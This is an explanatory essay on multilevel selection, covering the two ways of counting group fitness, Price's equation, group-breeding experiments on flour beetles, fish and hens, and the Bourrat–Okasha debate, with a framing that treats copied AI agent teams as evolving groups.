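# Two ways to count the fitness of groups, and how they apply to teams of AI agents

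## Two ways to count the success of a group

Multilevel selection is natural selection that acts on units of more than one size at the same time, such as cells and the bodies they make up, or ants and their colonies. In ordinary natural selection, biologists can usually get a rough measure of an animal's evolutionary success by counting its offspring. A group's offspring, however, could be either the new individuals its members produce or the new groups it founds, and the two counts can rank the same groups differently. The same problem arises with AI systems, because people now run them in teams and copy, alter and discard whole teams at once. Anyone who asks which kinds of team will become common has to decide which offspring to count.

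### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual statement of what natural selection requires comes from Lewontin's review *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduces Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates (fitness differences). Parents' contributions to future generations correlate with those of their offspring (heredity). While all three hold, the population evolves. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, thinks this is perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the process, but he offers two new formulations because such summaries can play two different roles.

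The principles do not require genes, and Lewontin points out that cultural inheritance would work as well as the Mendelian kind. They also do not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of nutrient broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. But the heredity condition requires fitness itself to be heritable, so that parents' fitness predicts that of their offspring. Lewontin's example is a population in which individuals with one copy each of two gene variants do best. Once the mixture of variants reaches a stable balance, parents' fitness no longer predicts that of their offspring. Individuals still vary and differ in fitness, but selection no longer changes the mixture.

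Because the principles are so general, Lewontin could replace "individual" with "population" and read "phenotype" (an organism's observable traits) as the distribution of phenotypes in the population. The argument also holds for species and for whole communities of species. Selection can act at several levels at once. In house mice, certain gene variants get into more than half of a carrier's successful sperm. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, so selection among mice works against the variants. A small population dies out if every mouse ends up with two copies of a sterilising variant, so there is also selection among populations. Lewontin acknowledged in 1970 that there was almost no direct evidence, from experiments or natural history, for claims about selection at levels other than the individual. Breeding experiments on groups later provided some.

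In his version for populations, a successful population increases its "proportional representation in the species", which could mean a larger share of the species' animals or a larger share of its populations.

### Members, collectives and the two counts

A collective, or group, is a set of lower-level units considered as one unit. The lower-level units are its members, which biologists often call "particles". The terms are relative, so an ant is both a member of its colony and a collective of cells.

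Collective fitness 1 is a group's success counted in offspring members, usually as the average per member. Collective fitness 2 is its success counted in offspring groups. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, restates an example by the philosopher Samir Okasha in which the two measures disagree. Group A produces twelve offspring, who form four groups of three, while Group B produces twelve, who form three groups of four. The groups are equally successful when counted in offspring members, but A is more successful when counted in offspring groups.

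The tie at twelve in the first count is between totals, whereas multilevel models mostly use averages. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, defines a group's fitness as the average relative fitness of its members, and Gardner's own equations do the same. A total is the average multiplied by the number of parents, so the two measures rank parent groups identically if the groups are all the same size. They can rank groups of unequal size differently. If three parents leave twelve offspring and six parents in another group leave eighteen, the larger group has the higher total, but the smaller group has the higher average, at four offspring per parent rather than three. Okasha assumes equal sizes to keep the mathematics simple, and notes that otherwise each group would need a weight equal to its number of members.

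Whether A and B tie therefore depends on how many parents each had, which the example does not include. If A began as a group of three and B as a group of four, then each founded groups of its own size, and the per-member averages are four and three, the same as the numbers of offspring groups. They match because the average divides the offspring by the size of the parent group, and the group count divides the same offspring by the size of the offspring groups. If every offspring joins exactly one group, the two numbers differ only when offspring groups differ in size from their parent.

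Both counts also assume that all offspring have equal value. Gardner doubts that this often holds when group sizes vary, because an individual in a group of three has a different social setting from one in a group of four, and small groups are rarely as productive as large ones. He would therefore weight each offspring by its expected long-term genetic contribution. This proposal bears on whether the two counts describe separate processes.

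### What Damuth and Heisler separated

In 1988 two biologists, Damuth and Heisler, sorted studies of multilevel selection into two kinds. They did so because they thought researchers with different goals had missed the difference and "generated needless controversy" as a result (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, 2005). Some of these researchers studied living populations and wanted to explain altruism, meaning behaviour that leaves the actor with fewer offspring and other individuals with more. Others studied the fossil record and wanted to know whether selection acts among species.

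The first group of researchers wants to explain how a trait can spread when it reduces its bearer's own number of offspring. In a simple example, there are two groups of ten animals. Each animal leaves one offspring, plus a quarter of an offspring for each altruist in its group (itself included), minus half an offspring if it is an altruist. Offspring are of the same type as their parent.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
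|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists and others at the start | 8 and 2 | 2 and 8 | 10 and 10 |
| Offspring of altruists | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Offspring of others | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Share of altruists at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of altruists among offspring | 77% | 14% | 55% |

Altruists lose ground inside each group and gain ground overall, because the group with more of them grew more, with 26 offspring against 14. An equation that George Price published in 1972 splits the change into those two parts:

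change in average trait = E[Cov_W(z, w)] + Cov_B(Z, W)

Here z is a member's trait (1 for an altruist, 0 for any other animal) and w is its relative fitness, its number of offspring divided by the population average. Z and W are the averages of z and w within a group. A covariance is positive when two quantities rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls. The first term is the covariance of z and w inside each group, averaged over the groups, which is −0.04 in the example. The second term is the covariance of Z and W across groups, which is +0.09. They add up to 0.05, the rise in the share of altruists from 50 to 55 percent.

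The group fitness in this calculation, W, is collective fitness 1. The calculation includes no offspring groups. Its result would be the same if the forty young animals scattered, because the groups matter only as surroundings that help or harm the animals in them. This is multilevel selection of the first kind (MLS1), in which the population has groups but the analysis tracks the frequencies of types of member.

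A palaeontologist might instead ask which kinds of species will be common in ten million years. Some species split into daughter species more readily than others, and some go extinct sooner. The fossil record preserves these events far better than it preserves how many young any one animal raised. Counting animals would not answer the question anyway, because a species with a huge population may rarely split and a rare one may split often. The natural measure is the number of daughter species, which is collective fitness 2. An analysis of this second kind of multilevel selection, or MLS2, tracks the frequencies of types of group as well as types of member, and counts each separately.

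Damuth and Heisler thought both approaches were legitimate and saw each as one aspect of any situation in which selection acts at several levels. Later writers have disagreed over whether the difference lies in nature or in the method of description, and the 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes the status of the various units of selection as a very active area of disagreement. *Levels of selection and macroevolution in organisms, colonies, and species* argues that biologists' uncritical use of mean member fitness has held back the understanding of how multilevel selection works in nature. It contends that treating a group's fitness as no more than its members' average makes it easy to explain away selection among species and every other kind of group.

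A group can score high on either count without being well designed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes much confusion to the assumption that a unit on which selection acts must also have adaptations of its own, and Gardner gives a mathematical reason for separating the two ideas. Selection reliably raises average group fitness only where selection within groups is nearly absent, for instance because the members are clones. In the altruism example, selection within groups still contributes −0.04, which pushes groups towards fewer altruists and fewer offspring.

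### When a group's success is a side effect

One group can be fitter than another simply because its members are fitter as individuals. Okasha discusses a case from the philosopher Elliott Sober in which taller organisms leave more offspring, whatever group they are in. Groups with more tall members then do better, but an organism would gain nothing by moving from a short group to a tall one. The link between a group's average height and its fitness is a cross-level by-product, a side effect of selection among members.

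Suppose the two groups of ten contain types A and B instead of altruists and others, and every A leaves three offspring and every B leaves one, regardless of group. Group 1, with eight A's and two B's, leaves 26 offspring, and group 2, with two A's and eight B's, leaves 14. These are the same totals as in the altruism example, and the between-group term of Price's equation is again 0.09. The equation therefore does not distinguish the altruism example, where this figure reflects a real benefit of living among altruists, from this one, where it reflects only the uneven spread of A's over the groups.

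Heisler and Damuth had proposed a remedy in 1987, a technique from the social sciences called contextual analysis. It assigns each individual two traits, its own and its group's average, and fits a regression with both:

w = β₁z + β₂Z + e

The coefficient β₁ gives the effect of an individual's trait on its own fitness with the group's average held constant, β₂ gives the effect of the group's average with the individual's trait held constant, and e is the residual. On this approach, group selection requires that β₂ differ from zero, meaning that knowing the group's average improves a prediction of an individual's fitness even when the individual's own trait is already known. For the A and B types, β₁ is 1 and β₂ is 0, so all the change comes from selection among individuals. For the altruists, β₁ is −0.25 and β₂ is 1.25, so the trait lowers its bearer's fitness, but a higher group average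 raises the fitness of everyone in the group.

Okasha concludes that contextual analysis is theoretically preferable to identifying group selection directly from Price's equation, although he concedes that some cases have considerations on both sides. He also stresses that Price's equation is statistical. A covariance between a trait and fitness is evidence that the trait affects fitness, but the true cause may be another trait correlated with it. Similarly, a nonzero β₂ does not by itself show that the group's character causes anyone's success.

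By-products can be misleading under the second count too. Suppose that groups split whenever they have enough members to form new groups of ten. Group 1, with 26 offspring, can found two full groups, and Group 2, with 14, only one. Someone counting new groups would see A-rich groups multiplying faster and might credit some advantage of A-rich groups as such, when they multiply faster only because A's breed faster than B's.

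### Heredity, chance and new individuals

For groups to evolve by selection in Lewontin's sense, offspring groups have to resemble the groups that founded them. Collective-level heritability measures this resemblance as the slope of the line that predicts an offspring group's trait from its parent group's. If two parent groups differ by ten percentage points in their share of altruists, and their offspring groups differ by five on average, the slope is 0.5. If the offspring from all groups mix in one pool and form new groups at random, the slope is zero.

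Mixing also matters for the members. If the forty offspring in the altruism example pooled and re-formed groups of ten at random, altruists would no longer be mostly with other altruists. Under the same rules, their share would fall by about 3.6 percentage points on average in the next generation. The earlier one-generation gain depended on altruists being grouped together, so it can continue only if something keeps them grouped.

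Group types can also become more or less common by chance alone. This is called group-level drift, and it is strongest when few groups compete. A flood that destroys half of a thousand colonies will leave the mix of types about the same, but one that destroys two of four colonies may eliminate a type that was no worse than the others.

In an evolutionary transition in individuality, units that once reproduced on their own evolve into a new kind of reproducing individual, as when free-living cells gave rise to animals. Biologists often use the two counts to describe such transitions, and their most common example is the green algae that range from single cells to large colonies.

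### What an agent team is

An AI agent is built on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model's abilities come from its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. To use the weights, a computer loads them and starts an instance, a running process that handles one stream of text. Many instances can run from the same weights at once, each producing different output because it is given different text.

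The instance begins with a prompt, text that sets out a role, a task and some rules. Software around the model connects it to tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent is a running instance that has its own instructions and works through this loop.

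An agent team is several AI agents working on a shared task. In a common arrangement, one coordinating agent divides up the task and writes a prompt for each of the others. To fix a software bug, it might start one agent to trace the cause, another to write a correction and a third to test it. It then reads their results and either assembles an answer or assigns more work. All the agents may run on the same weights and differ only in their prompts, or the team may combine several models. The agents often stop running once the task is finished.

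The template remains. It is the stored description from which someone launched the team, and it includes the choice of models, the agents' roles, prompts and tools, and sometimes a memory, meaning notes saved from earlier tasks. A template can be as small as a few pages of text, and a person can copy it, change one role and launch the result in a minute. In the vocabulary of multilevel selection, the agents are the members and the team is the collective. Two teams launched from the same template may behave differently, because their tasks differ and because a language model's choice of words is usually partly random.

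## Flour beetles and caged hens: groups bred by an experimenter

A person who scores several agent templates, copies the best one and deletes the rest is breeding groups. Biologists have bred groups of animals in much the same way since the 1970s. They decided which groups would have successors and how many, so their experiments had an explicit rule for what counted as a group's success.

### Wade's beetles

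The flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* can live its whole life in flour, so an experimenter can keep a whole population in a small container. Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, counted the adults in each of a set of such populations every 37 days. In one treatment he founded the next set from the populations with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. A control series had no selection among populations, which let him see how selection among individual beetles alone affected adult numbers.

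The control populations shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50 in nine intervals. A likely reason is that the larvae eat eggs, which feeds the larvae but removes future adults from the population. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* (Baer, Travis and Higgins, 2000), which reports a similar experiment on fish, describes this cannibalism as a genetically based behaviour through which population size evolves in flour beetles.

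Despite the decline, the selected treatments responded within three or four generations and sometimes differed from the controls by more than 200 percent. Selection among populations worked against selection within them in the treatment for large numbers, but in the same direction in the treatment for small numbers.

### Migrant pools and propagule pools

An experimenter who discards some of the groups has to replace them with new groups bred from the ones kept. In a migrant pool, the experimenter mixes the members of all the kept groups and draws new groups from the mixture at random. In a propagule pool, all the founders of each new group come from one kept group. Wade used a propagule pool, whereas the early mathematical models of group selection had assumed a migrant pool. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, gives this difference as one reason why real groups responded to selection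 more strongly than biologists had expected from the models.

A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose members come in two types that breed true, and let p be the share of one type in a winning group, p̄ the average share over the winners and V the variance of p among them. If the winners contribute equally and each new group has n founders, the variance among the new groups is

migrant pool: p̄(1 − p̄)/n

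propagule pool: V + (average of p(1 − p))/n

In a migrant pool, the new groups differ only by chance. In a propagule pool, they also inherit the differences among their parents. In the altruism example, the two groups of ten have 80 and 20 percent altruists, so the variance in the share of altruists is 0.09. If each group starts the same number of new groups of ten, the expected variance among the new groups is 0.025 with a migrant pool and 0.106 with a propagule pool.

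The gap in variance between migrant and propagule pools widens with time. If many groups of ten start as random draws from a population with equal numbers of each type, the variance among them is 0.025, and a migrant pool returns it to that value every round. With a propagule pool and no selection, the variance reaches about 0.10 in the fifth round and 0.16 in the tenth. Its limit is 0.25, when every group consists of a single type. Selection among groups requires differences between them, so a propagule pool gives it far more variation to act on.

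Goodnight connects this to kin selection, for which the biologist W. D. Hamilton had shown that altruism can evolve if its cost to the actor, divided by its benefit to others, is less than the relatedness between them. Goodnight argues that Hamilton's relatedness is more generally the proportion of the variation that lies among groups, and that family ties are only one way of raising it. In the example, this proportion is a tenth under a migrant pool and rises to almost two thirds by the tenth round of a propagule pool.

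A propagule pool also gives each new group a single parent group, so the experimenter can measure both collective fitness 2 (the number of offspring groups) and collective-level heritability. When new groups are drawn from a mixture of the winners' members, they have no particular parent group. The experimenter can then count how many members each winner put into the mixture (collective fitness 1) but can't assign it any offspring groups.

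Goodnight's own experiment with thale cress, a small weed, used the propagule method. Each treatment had nine populations of 16 plants. He measured leaf area, kept the three populations with the largest average, the three with the smallest, or three at random, depending on the treatment, and used each to start three new ones. Within each surviving population he also chose eight plants as parents, again the largest, the smallest or a random set, and each parent contributed two offspring to each new population. Combining the three rules for populations with the three rules for plants gave nine treatments, which let him separate the effects of the two kinds of selection. Baer and colleagues list this study among those in which a trait responded to selection among groups although it had not responded to selection among individuals. That result is hard to explain as a cross-level by-product, because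 choosing the best individuals should then have worked too.

Unlike individuals, groups can pass on a set of interactions. In a later experiment, Goodnight kept two species of flour beetle together as small communities and selected whole communities for the population size or the emigration rate of one of the species. The communities responded to selection, but the differences between the selected lines disappeared when he separated the species. When he paired a selected species with an unselected strain of the other, the differences in emigration returned but those in population size did not. The response in population size therefore depended on both species having evolved together, and a breeder who picked individual beetles of one species could not have selected for it directly.

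Baer and colleagues kept a small livebearing fish in eight lines of four tanks each. Every six weeks they counted the fish and kept the two tanks with the most fish in half of the lines and the two with the fewest in the others. They then mixed the fish from the two kept tanks in each line and divided them among four tanks again. They chose this method, a migrant pool, to limit inbreeding, which can reduce a population's numbers without any adaptation, although they knew that a propagule pool would probably give a stronger response.

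After six rounds there was no detectable response. The lines selected for large numbers averaged about 160 fish per tank and the others about 143, a difference within the variation among lines. In the lines bred for large numbers, the chosen tanks exceeded the average by roughly 10 to 20 percent each round, so selection was not weak, but the differences between tanks were not inherited. Baer and colleagues estimated collective-level heritability from the ratio of the response to the selection applied, and six of the eight estimates were below zero.

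This experiment is not a controlled comparison with Wade's beetles, because the species differed as well as the method. Each tank also began a round with about forty fish, enough to make random differences between tanks small. Baer and colleagues concluded that selection through the extinction of groups may work only when populations are very small or exchange few migrants. Goodnight's table of twelve laboratory studies, eight of them on flour beetles, reports a significant response in every one, but it omits this experiment, published five years earlier.

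### Muir's hens

Laying hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes fatally, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the harm. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) reports an attempt to solve the problem by breeding. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, he placed each sire family (hens with the same father) in a cage together and kept or rejected the family as a whole. An unselected control line with about as many breeding birds lived in one-bird cages. Its death rate indicated how many hens would die in a year without cage-mates to peck them.

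In the selected line, 68 percent of hens died within the year in the second generation and 8.8 percent in the sixth, compared with 9.1 percent of the solitary control hens. Marín (2026), in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, adds that over the same generations average survival rose from 169 to 348 days and egg production from 91 to 237 eggs per hen. Most of the extra eggs came from longer lives, since survival doubled while eggs per day survived rose by about a quarter, from about 0.54 to 0.68.

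Because the control hens lived alone, better care over the years could in principle explain part of the fall in deaths. A companion experiment by Craig and Muir (1996) helps to rule this out. After seven generations, they put the selected line, the unselected control and a commercial strain through the same test, using 48 cages of twelve hens from each stock, all with intact beaks. According to Marín, the selected hens were less cannibalistic and had feathers in better condition than either of the other stocks.

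A breeder who looked only at individual records would have had trouble getting the same result. The record of a hen caged alone doesn't reflect how she would treat a neighbour, and an aggressive hen in a shared cage may have a good record because she harms her neighbours. The record of the whole cage includes that harm. Marín finds that farm breeding almost always raises yields when it selects on group traits or accounts for the effects of one animal's genes on another. Marín also cites an argument that a century of breeding wheat for yield in north-western China was partly unconscious group selection, which left the plants with smaller, deeper and less branched roots.

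### What the experimenters counted

According to Bashey and Lively (2009), an advantage of artificial selection is that group fitness is "strictly defined by the experimenter". The trait that an experimenter measured therefore has to be distinguished from the fitness that the experimenter assigned to each group.

Wade counted the adults in each population. This count is close to collective fitness 1 taken as a total, since it records how many members a population has produced. But he rewarded populations with new populations, so collective fitness 2 drove the experiment. In the treatment for large numbers, the two measures gave the same ranking, because he let the populations that produced the most beetles found the most new populations. In the treatment for small numbers, he arranged for populations that produced fewer beetles to found more new ones. Collective fitness 2 still measured success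 there, though collective fitness 1 would have ranked the populations in the opposite order.

Muir's hens are harder to classify. The eggs recorded for a cage measured its production, not its offspring. A family's evolutionary success was the number of birds it supplied as parents of the next generation, which is closer to collective fitness 1. Offspring cages could be counted only through the fathers, because all the hens in a cage had the same father, from a single earlier family, while their mothers could have come from other families. The scheme therefore fell somewhere between a propagule pool and a migrant pool, with more difference between cages than random mixing would have left.

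The groups did not reproduce in either experiment, since a container of beetles does not divide and a cage of hens does not found another cage. Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, hold that the second kind of selection requires groups to reproduce in the ordinary sense, by producing more groups. Wade's populations meet this requirement only if we count Wade as part of their life cycle.

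Without an experimenter's help, a more productive group may produce one larger new group rather than more groups. Kramer and Meunier illustrate this with pairs of animals that start with three offspring each. Each altruist gives up one offspring so that its partner can have four more. Two non-altruists therefore raise six young, a mixed pair nine and two altruists twelve. Each brood then forms one new group, so there is no selection among the pairs when fitness is counted in offspring groups, even though some pairs have twice as many offspring as others.

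Selection among groups can therefore be strong and fast even when the groups cannot reproduce themselves. The experimenter determines how many offspring groups each group leaves, and the propagule method makes those offspring resemble their parent group. If the experimenter stops choosing, the beetles return to the conditions of the control series, where selection within populations reduced the number of adults by three quarters. Groups can escape those conditions only if they acquire a way to reproduce themselves, as some bacteria have done in the laboratory. The same would apply to AI teams that people had stopped copying.

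### How many studies there are, and what they were

Marín, Wade and three co-authors reviewed the research on multilevel selection to correct the belief that it lacks evidence. A database search found 2,950 articles that mentioned it. Excluding unrelated work left 1,829, of which only 414 were empirical. The reviewers then removed 166 that offered selection among groups only as a possible explanation and added 32 from a second search, for a total of 280 studies published between 1976 and 2024.

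| Setting | Category | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Laboratory experiments, such as Wade's | 107 |
| | Breeding through group selection, such as the hens | 32 |
| | Artificial selection of communities or clumps of cells | 22 |
| | Psychology experiments | 19 |
| Natural populations | Contextual analysis, or effects of one individual's genes on another | 54 |
| | Effects of group properties on members | 18 |
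| | Analyses of existing datasets | 18 |
| | Selection on cultural traits | 10 |

The table merges two of the review's nine categories. None of the nine corresponds to a way of counting group fitness, and the review's definition of multilevel selection covers both kinds. The field studies fit the first count better, since more than half of them examine how an individual's neighbours affect its traits or reproduction, which requires no offspring groups. Only two of the 280 studies examined selection among species, where the second count seems most natural.

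A study counts as "support" here if it explicitly measured selection at more than one level, even if the individual level mattered more. To compare strengths, the reviewers collected the individual and group coefficients for body size, or a proxy for it, from 21 contextual analyses of natural populations. The results varied widely. In one study of jewelweed, a wild plant, group selection was stronger than individual selection and ran in the opposite direction. In others, the two were similar or individual selection clearly dominated. Marín names ten studies, nearly half the sample, in which selection was stronger among individuals.

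Marín, Clark and colleagues claimed in the abstract of an earlier preprint with the same title that selection in these analyses was comparably strong across levels. They dropped this claim from the published abstract. In the main text of both versions, they say that no generalisation is possible and that each case needs its own investigation. This is a fairer reading of the coefficients, which differ in both size and sign.

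The 280 studies do not show how often multilevel selection occurs, because researchers choose populations in which they suspect that groups matter, and in 180 of the studies they set up the conditions themselves. Marín also expects that journals favour positive results, so studies that found no selection at a higher level are probably missing, and the search would have missed work by biologists who avoid the term. Marín concludes that multilevel selection is "a powerful evolutionary force in nature". To establish how often it acts without an experimenter's help, biologists would need to measure it in wild populations chosen without regard to whether they expected to find it.

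## Few large groups or many small ones: are the two kinds of selection two processes?

Wade made the two counts rank his beetle populations in opposite orders by rewarding the populations with the fewest beetles. In *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation* (2023), the philosopher of biology Pierrick Bourrat describes two imaginary lineages in which the counts disagree without an experimenter's help. He uses them to show that a lasting disagreement requires unusual conditions. He concludes that the two kinds of multilevel selection are two descriptions of one process, whereas Okasha had argued that they are different processes. If Okasha is right, a disagreement between the counts can reveal two causes, but if Bourrat is right, it usually means that someone has measured fitness over different periods or in different conditions.

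### Two imaginary lineages

A type A group always produces two offspring groups, which together have three times as many members as their parent. A type B group always produces three offspring groups, which together have twice as many members as their parent. Offspring groups have the same type as their parent, and all groups reproduce at the same time. Bourrat gives no starting size, so I assume each lineage begins with one group of 36 members.

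| Generation | A: groups | A: members | A: members per group | B: groups | B: members | B: members per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 36 | 36 | 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 1 | 2 | 108 | 54 | 3 | 72 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 324 | 81 | 9 | 144 | 16 |
| 8 | 256 | 236,196 | 923 | 6,561 | 9,216 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 512 | 708,588 | 1,384 | 19,683 | 18,432 | 0.9 |

After two generations, A has 69 percent of the members and B has 69 percent of the groups. The gap widens with every generation, and it can't come from measuring over different periods, because both counts cover the same births. The example depends on reading Bourrat's multiples as totals for the whole brood. If each new group were instead three times the size of its parent in A and twice the size in B, both lineages would multiply their members by six each generation and would tie on members.

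The disagreement can go on forever only if group size has no limits. B's groups shrink by a third in each generation, and by the ninth generation B would need 19,683 groups but have only 18,432 members. A's groups grow by half in each generation and would have almost seven million members each after thirty generations.

The number of members equals the number of groups times their average size, so over many generations members can multiply faster than groups only if the average group keeps growing, and more slowly only if it keeps shrinking. If group size stays within fixed limits, however wide, the two long-run growth rates must be equal.

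Which lineage wins still depends on how the limits take effect. Suppose they change how groups divide. A's full groups split into three instead of two, and B's split into two instead of three because smaller groups would die. A then triples and B doubles by either count, so the early count of members was the better forecast. Suppose instead the limits change how fast members breed. Crowding slows A's members until each full group can fill only two new ones, while B's members have more food each and breed faster until each group can fill three. A then doubles and B triples, so the early count of groups was the better forecast.

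In *Levels of selection and macroevolution in organisms, colonies, and species*, Simpson, Halling and Leventhal propose including this change in size in the definition of fitness. They revive the biologist Leigh Van Valen's idea that expansion is a component of fitness, so births and deaths among members appear at the group level as growth or shrinkage of the group. In the example, expansion connects the two counts. A's members triple because its groups double in number and grow by half, and B's members double because its groups triple in number and shrink by a third. Simpson and his co-authors, like Bourrat, regard the forms of multilevel selection as one basic process.

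### An equation for each count

Price's equation, which split the change in the altruism example into two parts, has a version for each kind of selection. For the first kind,

change in average trait = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov_k(w, z)]

As before, w and z are a member's relative fitness and trait, and W and Z are their averages within a group. Cov_k is the covariance inside group k. The first term measures selection between groups and the second selection within them. For the second kind,

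change in average trait = Cov(Y, Z) + E[Y ΔZ]

Here Y is a group's relative fitness, the number of its offspring groups divided by the population average. ΔZ is the average trait of a group's offspring groups minus the group's own trait. The change equals the covariance between groups' traits and their relative fitness, plus a transmission term that accounts for trait differences between parent and offspring groups.

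Let the trait be 1 for lineage A and 0 for lineage B. In the first generation, W is 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so the first-kind equation gives a change of +0.1. Y is 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, so the second-kind equation gives −0.1. The other terms are zero because all members of a group have the same trait and pass it on unchanged. Both results are correct, since A's share rises from 50 to 60 percent of the members and falls from 50 to 40 percent of the groups.

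In the altruism example, the two groups of ten left 26 and 14 offspring. Suppose the offspring pair up, so that one group founds thirteen new groups and the other seven. The second-kind equation then gives 0.09 − 0.04, the same numbers as the first-kind equation. The −0.04 represents selection against altruists inside groups in the first-kind equation, but imperfect inheritance from parent groups to offspring groups in the second. Inheritance is imperfect because the offspring groups average 77 and 14 percent altruists, while their parent groups had 80 and 20 percent.

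Bourrat describes the second-kind equation as a coarse-grained version of the first, because it combines everything that happens inside a group into one difference between parent and offspring groups. He calls the two congruent but not equivalent. Researchers need the first-kind equation to separate selection inside groups from imperfect inheritance among their members, but they have to use the second if they can observe only whole groups.

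Now suppose each brood stays together, so there are again two groups, one of 26 and one of 14. Each parent group has left one offspring group, so Cov(Y, Z) is zero and only the transmission term remains, at about −0.044. The average group has gone from 50 to 46 percent altruists, although the share of altruists among all the animals has risen from 50 to 55 percent. The two equations now describe different averages, because one weights animals equally and the other weights groups equally. Bourrat's derivation assumes groups of equal size, which makes the two averages the same. He says his conclusions do not depend on this assumption, though he notes that unequal groups would need a weighted average. Without that weighting, altruism in this example spreads by one measure and declines by the other.

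### Is the difference in nature?

Okasha's book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006) treats the two kinds of selection as "causal processes which either do or do not occur". On this view, a zoologist who counts animals and a palaeontologist who counts species are studying different processes, not describing the same events in two ways. The idea of applying the logic of selection directly to species is older. In *The Theory of Evolution by Natural Selection*, Arnold and Fristrup (1982) argued that gene variants, individuals and species all branch, persist and pass on characters, and they expanded Price's equation accordingly.

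In *Okasha's Unintended Argument for Toolbox Theorizing* (2010), the philosopher Kenneth Waters pressed Okasha on whether he meant two processes or two ways of modelling one. On Waters's reading, Okasha's book begins by claiming that Price's equation reveals the fundamentals of all selection, then gives up that ambition. At critical points, Okasha chooses between Price's method and contextual analysis, and between the two kinds of selection, by weighing their advantages and drawbacks, and his choice varies from case to case. Price's approach is itself a family of equations that divide up the causes differently. Waters recommends that biologists treat all these methods as a toolbox and use whichever suits the problem. Okasha replied in 2011 that the difference between the two kinds of selection is factual, but admitted that a researcher's interests may determine which process to study.

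Gardner argues that the two counts agree once offspring are properly weighted by reproductive value, an individual's expected long-term genetic contribution to future generations. He calculates this value as if no gene variant had any further effect on survival or reproduction, so that it reflects the advantages of an individual's position and not of its genes. A group's reproductive value is the sum of its members' values, so adding up the values of a parent group's offspring one by one gives the same total as adding them up group by group.

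In Okasha's example, Group A produced four groups of three and Group B produced three groups of four. If an individual in a group of three has a value of 1, the comparison depends on the value of an individual in a group of four.

| Value of an individual in a group of four | Total value of A's offspring | Total value of B's offspring | Which simple count gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
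| 1 | 12 | 12 | Counting members |
| 0.75 | 12 | 9 | Counting groups |
| 1.25 | 12 | 15 | Neither |

At 0.75, a group of four is worth as much as a group of three, so counting groups is correct. Gardner expects this only where competition for space or food is so strong that small groups produce as much as large ones. At 1.25, B is ahead, although one count gives a tie and the other puts A first. Each simple count is right only under a particular assumption about the effect of group size.

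Gardner adopts neither kind of selection, because his equations track the average of a heritable score that he can assign to any entity with genes. Under his approach, some groups have no meaningful fitness. For example, if a parasitic wasp lays one son and one daughter in a caterpillar, the siblings form a clear group and compete for food. But Gardner measures males' success relative to other males and females' relative to other females, and there may be no way to combine the two into one figure for the pair.

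### From parts to wholes

Bourrat's argument starts from the premise that a group consists only of its members. Two groups can then differ only if their members, or the relations between those members, differ. Philosophers say that the group's properties supervene on those of its members. He leaves out groups that share members or contain something besides them, because the two counts would then cover partly different things.

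Given this dependence, Bourrat argues, some rule, which he calls a map, must connect members' fitness to the number of offspring groups. In simple cases the map is easy to find. If a group of ten has members with two offspring each, the twenty offspring can found two groups of ten, and the group's fitness is 2 by either count. An extra offspring raises both figures by 0.1. If the new groups have three members on average, the parent founds more of them, but their number is still proportional to the number of offspring. Bourrat contends that a map exists even where biologists can't find it.

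Okasha had anticipated this argument. He accepts that what happens to a group depends on what happens to its members, but he argues that a group's success could depend on some property of its members other than their fitness. Selection among groups could then rest on lower-level processes that are not themselves selection. The philosopher Elliott Sober agrees. B's three offspring groups illustrate the point, since the number of pieces a group breaks into might depend on how firmly its members stick together, which need not affect how many offspring the members have.

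Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, replies that fitness is an expected rate of reproduction in a given environment, and so a long-run property. If groups cannot grow without limit, a type of member can take over a population in the long run only by filling more and more groups. Otherwise altruists could become almost the whole population while groups of altruists went almost extinct, which is absurd. He compares the two levels to the friction on a rolling ball and the friction on its atoms, which no physicist would call independent. But he concedes that Okasha's argument would be valid if fitness were not a long-run property, or if group size did not constrain how many offspring members have.

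Bourrat and Okasha therefore disagree less about the logic than about what fitness means. Bourrat argues soundly that the two counts can't diverge forever in groups of limited size. But it doesn't follow that the number of groups founded this generation depends on the number of young born this generation, so in that narrower sense Okasha's point about stickiness holds.

Bourrat's algebra cannot close this gap. He writes a member's true fitness as its measured fitness plus an error, and he takes a group's fitness counted in offspring groups to be the average of its members' true fitness. Substituting both into the second-kind equation yields the first-kind equation plus several terms containing the errors. But any difference between two numbers can be called an error, so the result supports the one-process view only for readers who already accept that a group's offspring-group count is an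 average of some property of its members. Only the argument about long-run fitness and limited size supports that premise.

Bourrat accepts that two levels of selection could be independent in a weaker sense, consistent with groups depending on their members. But by his test, neither the multilevel Price equation nor two versions of contextual analysis captures even this weaker independence. He proposes another way of dividing Price's equation that he thinks does. So the between-group and within-group terms in the altruism example, 0.09 and −0.04, do not measure two forces that can be adjusted separately.

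### How long the long run is

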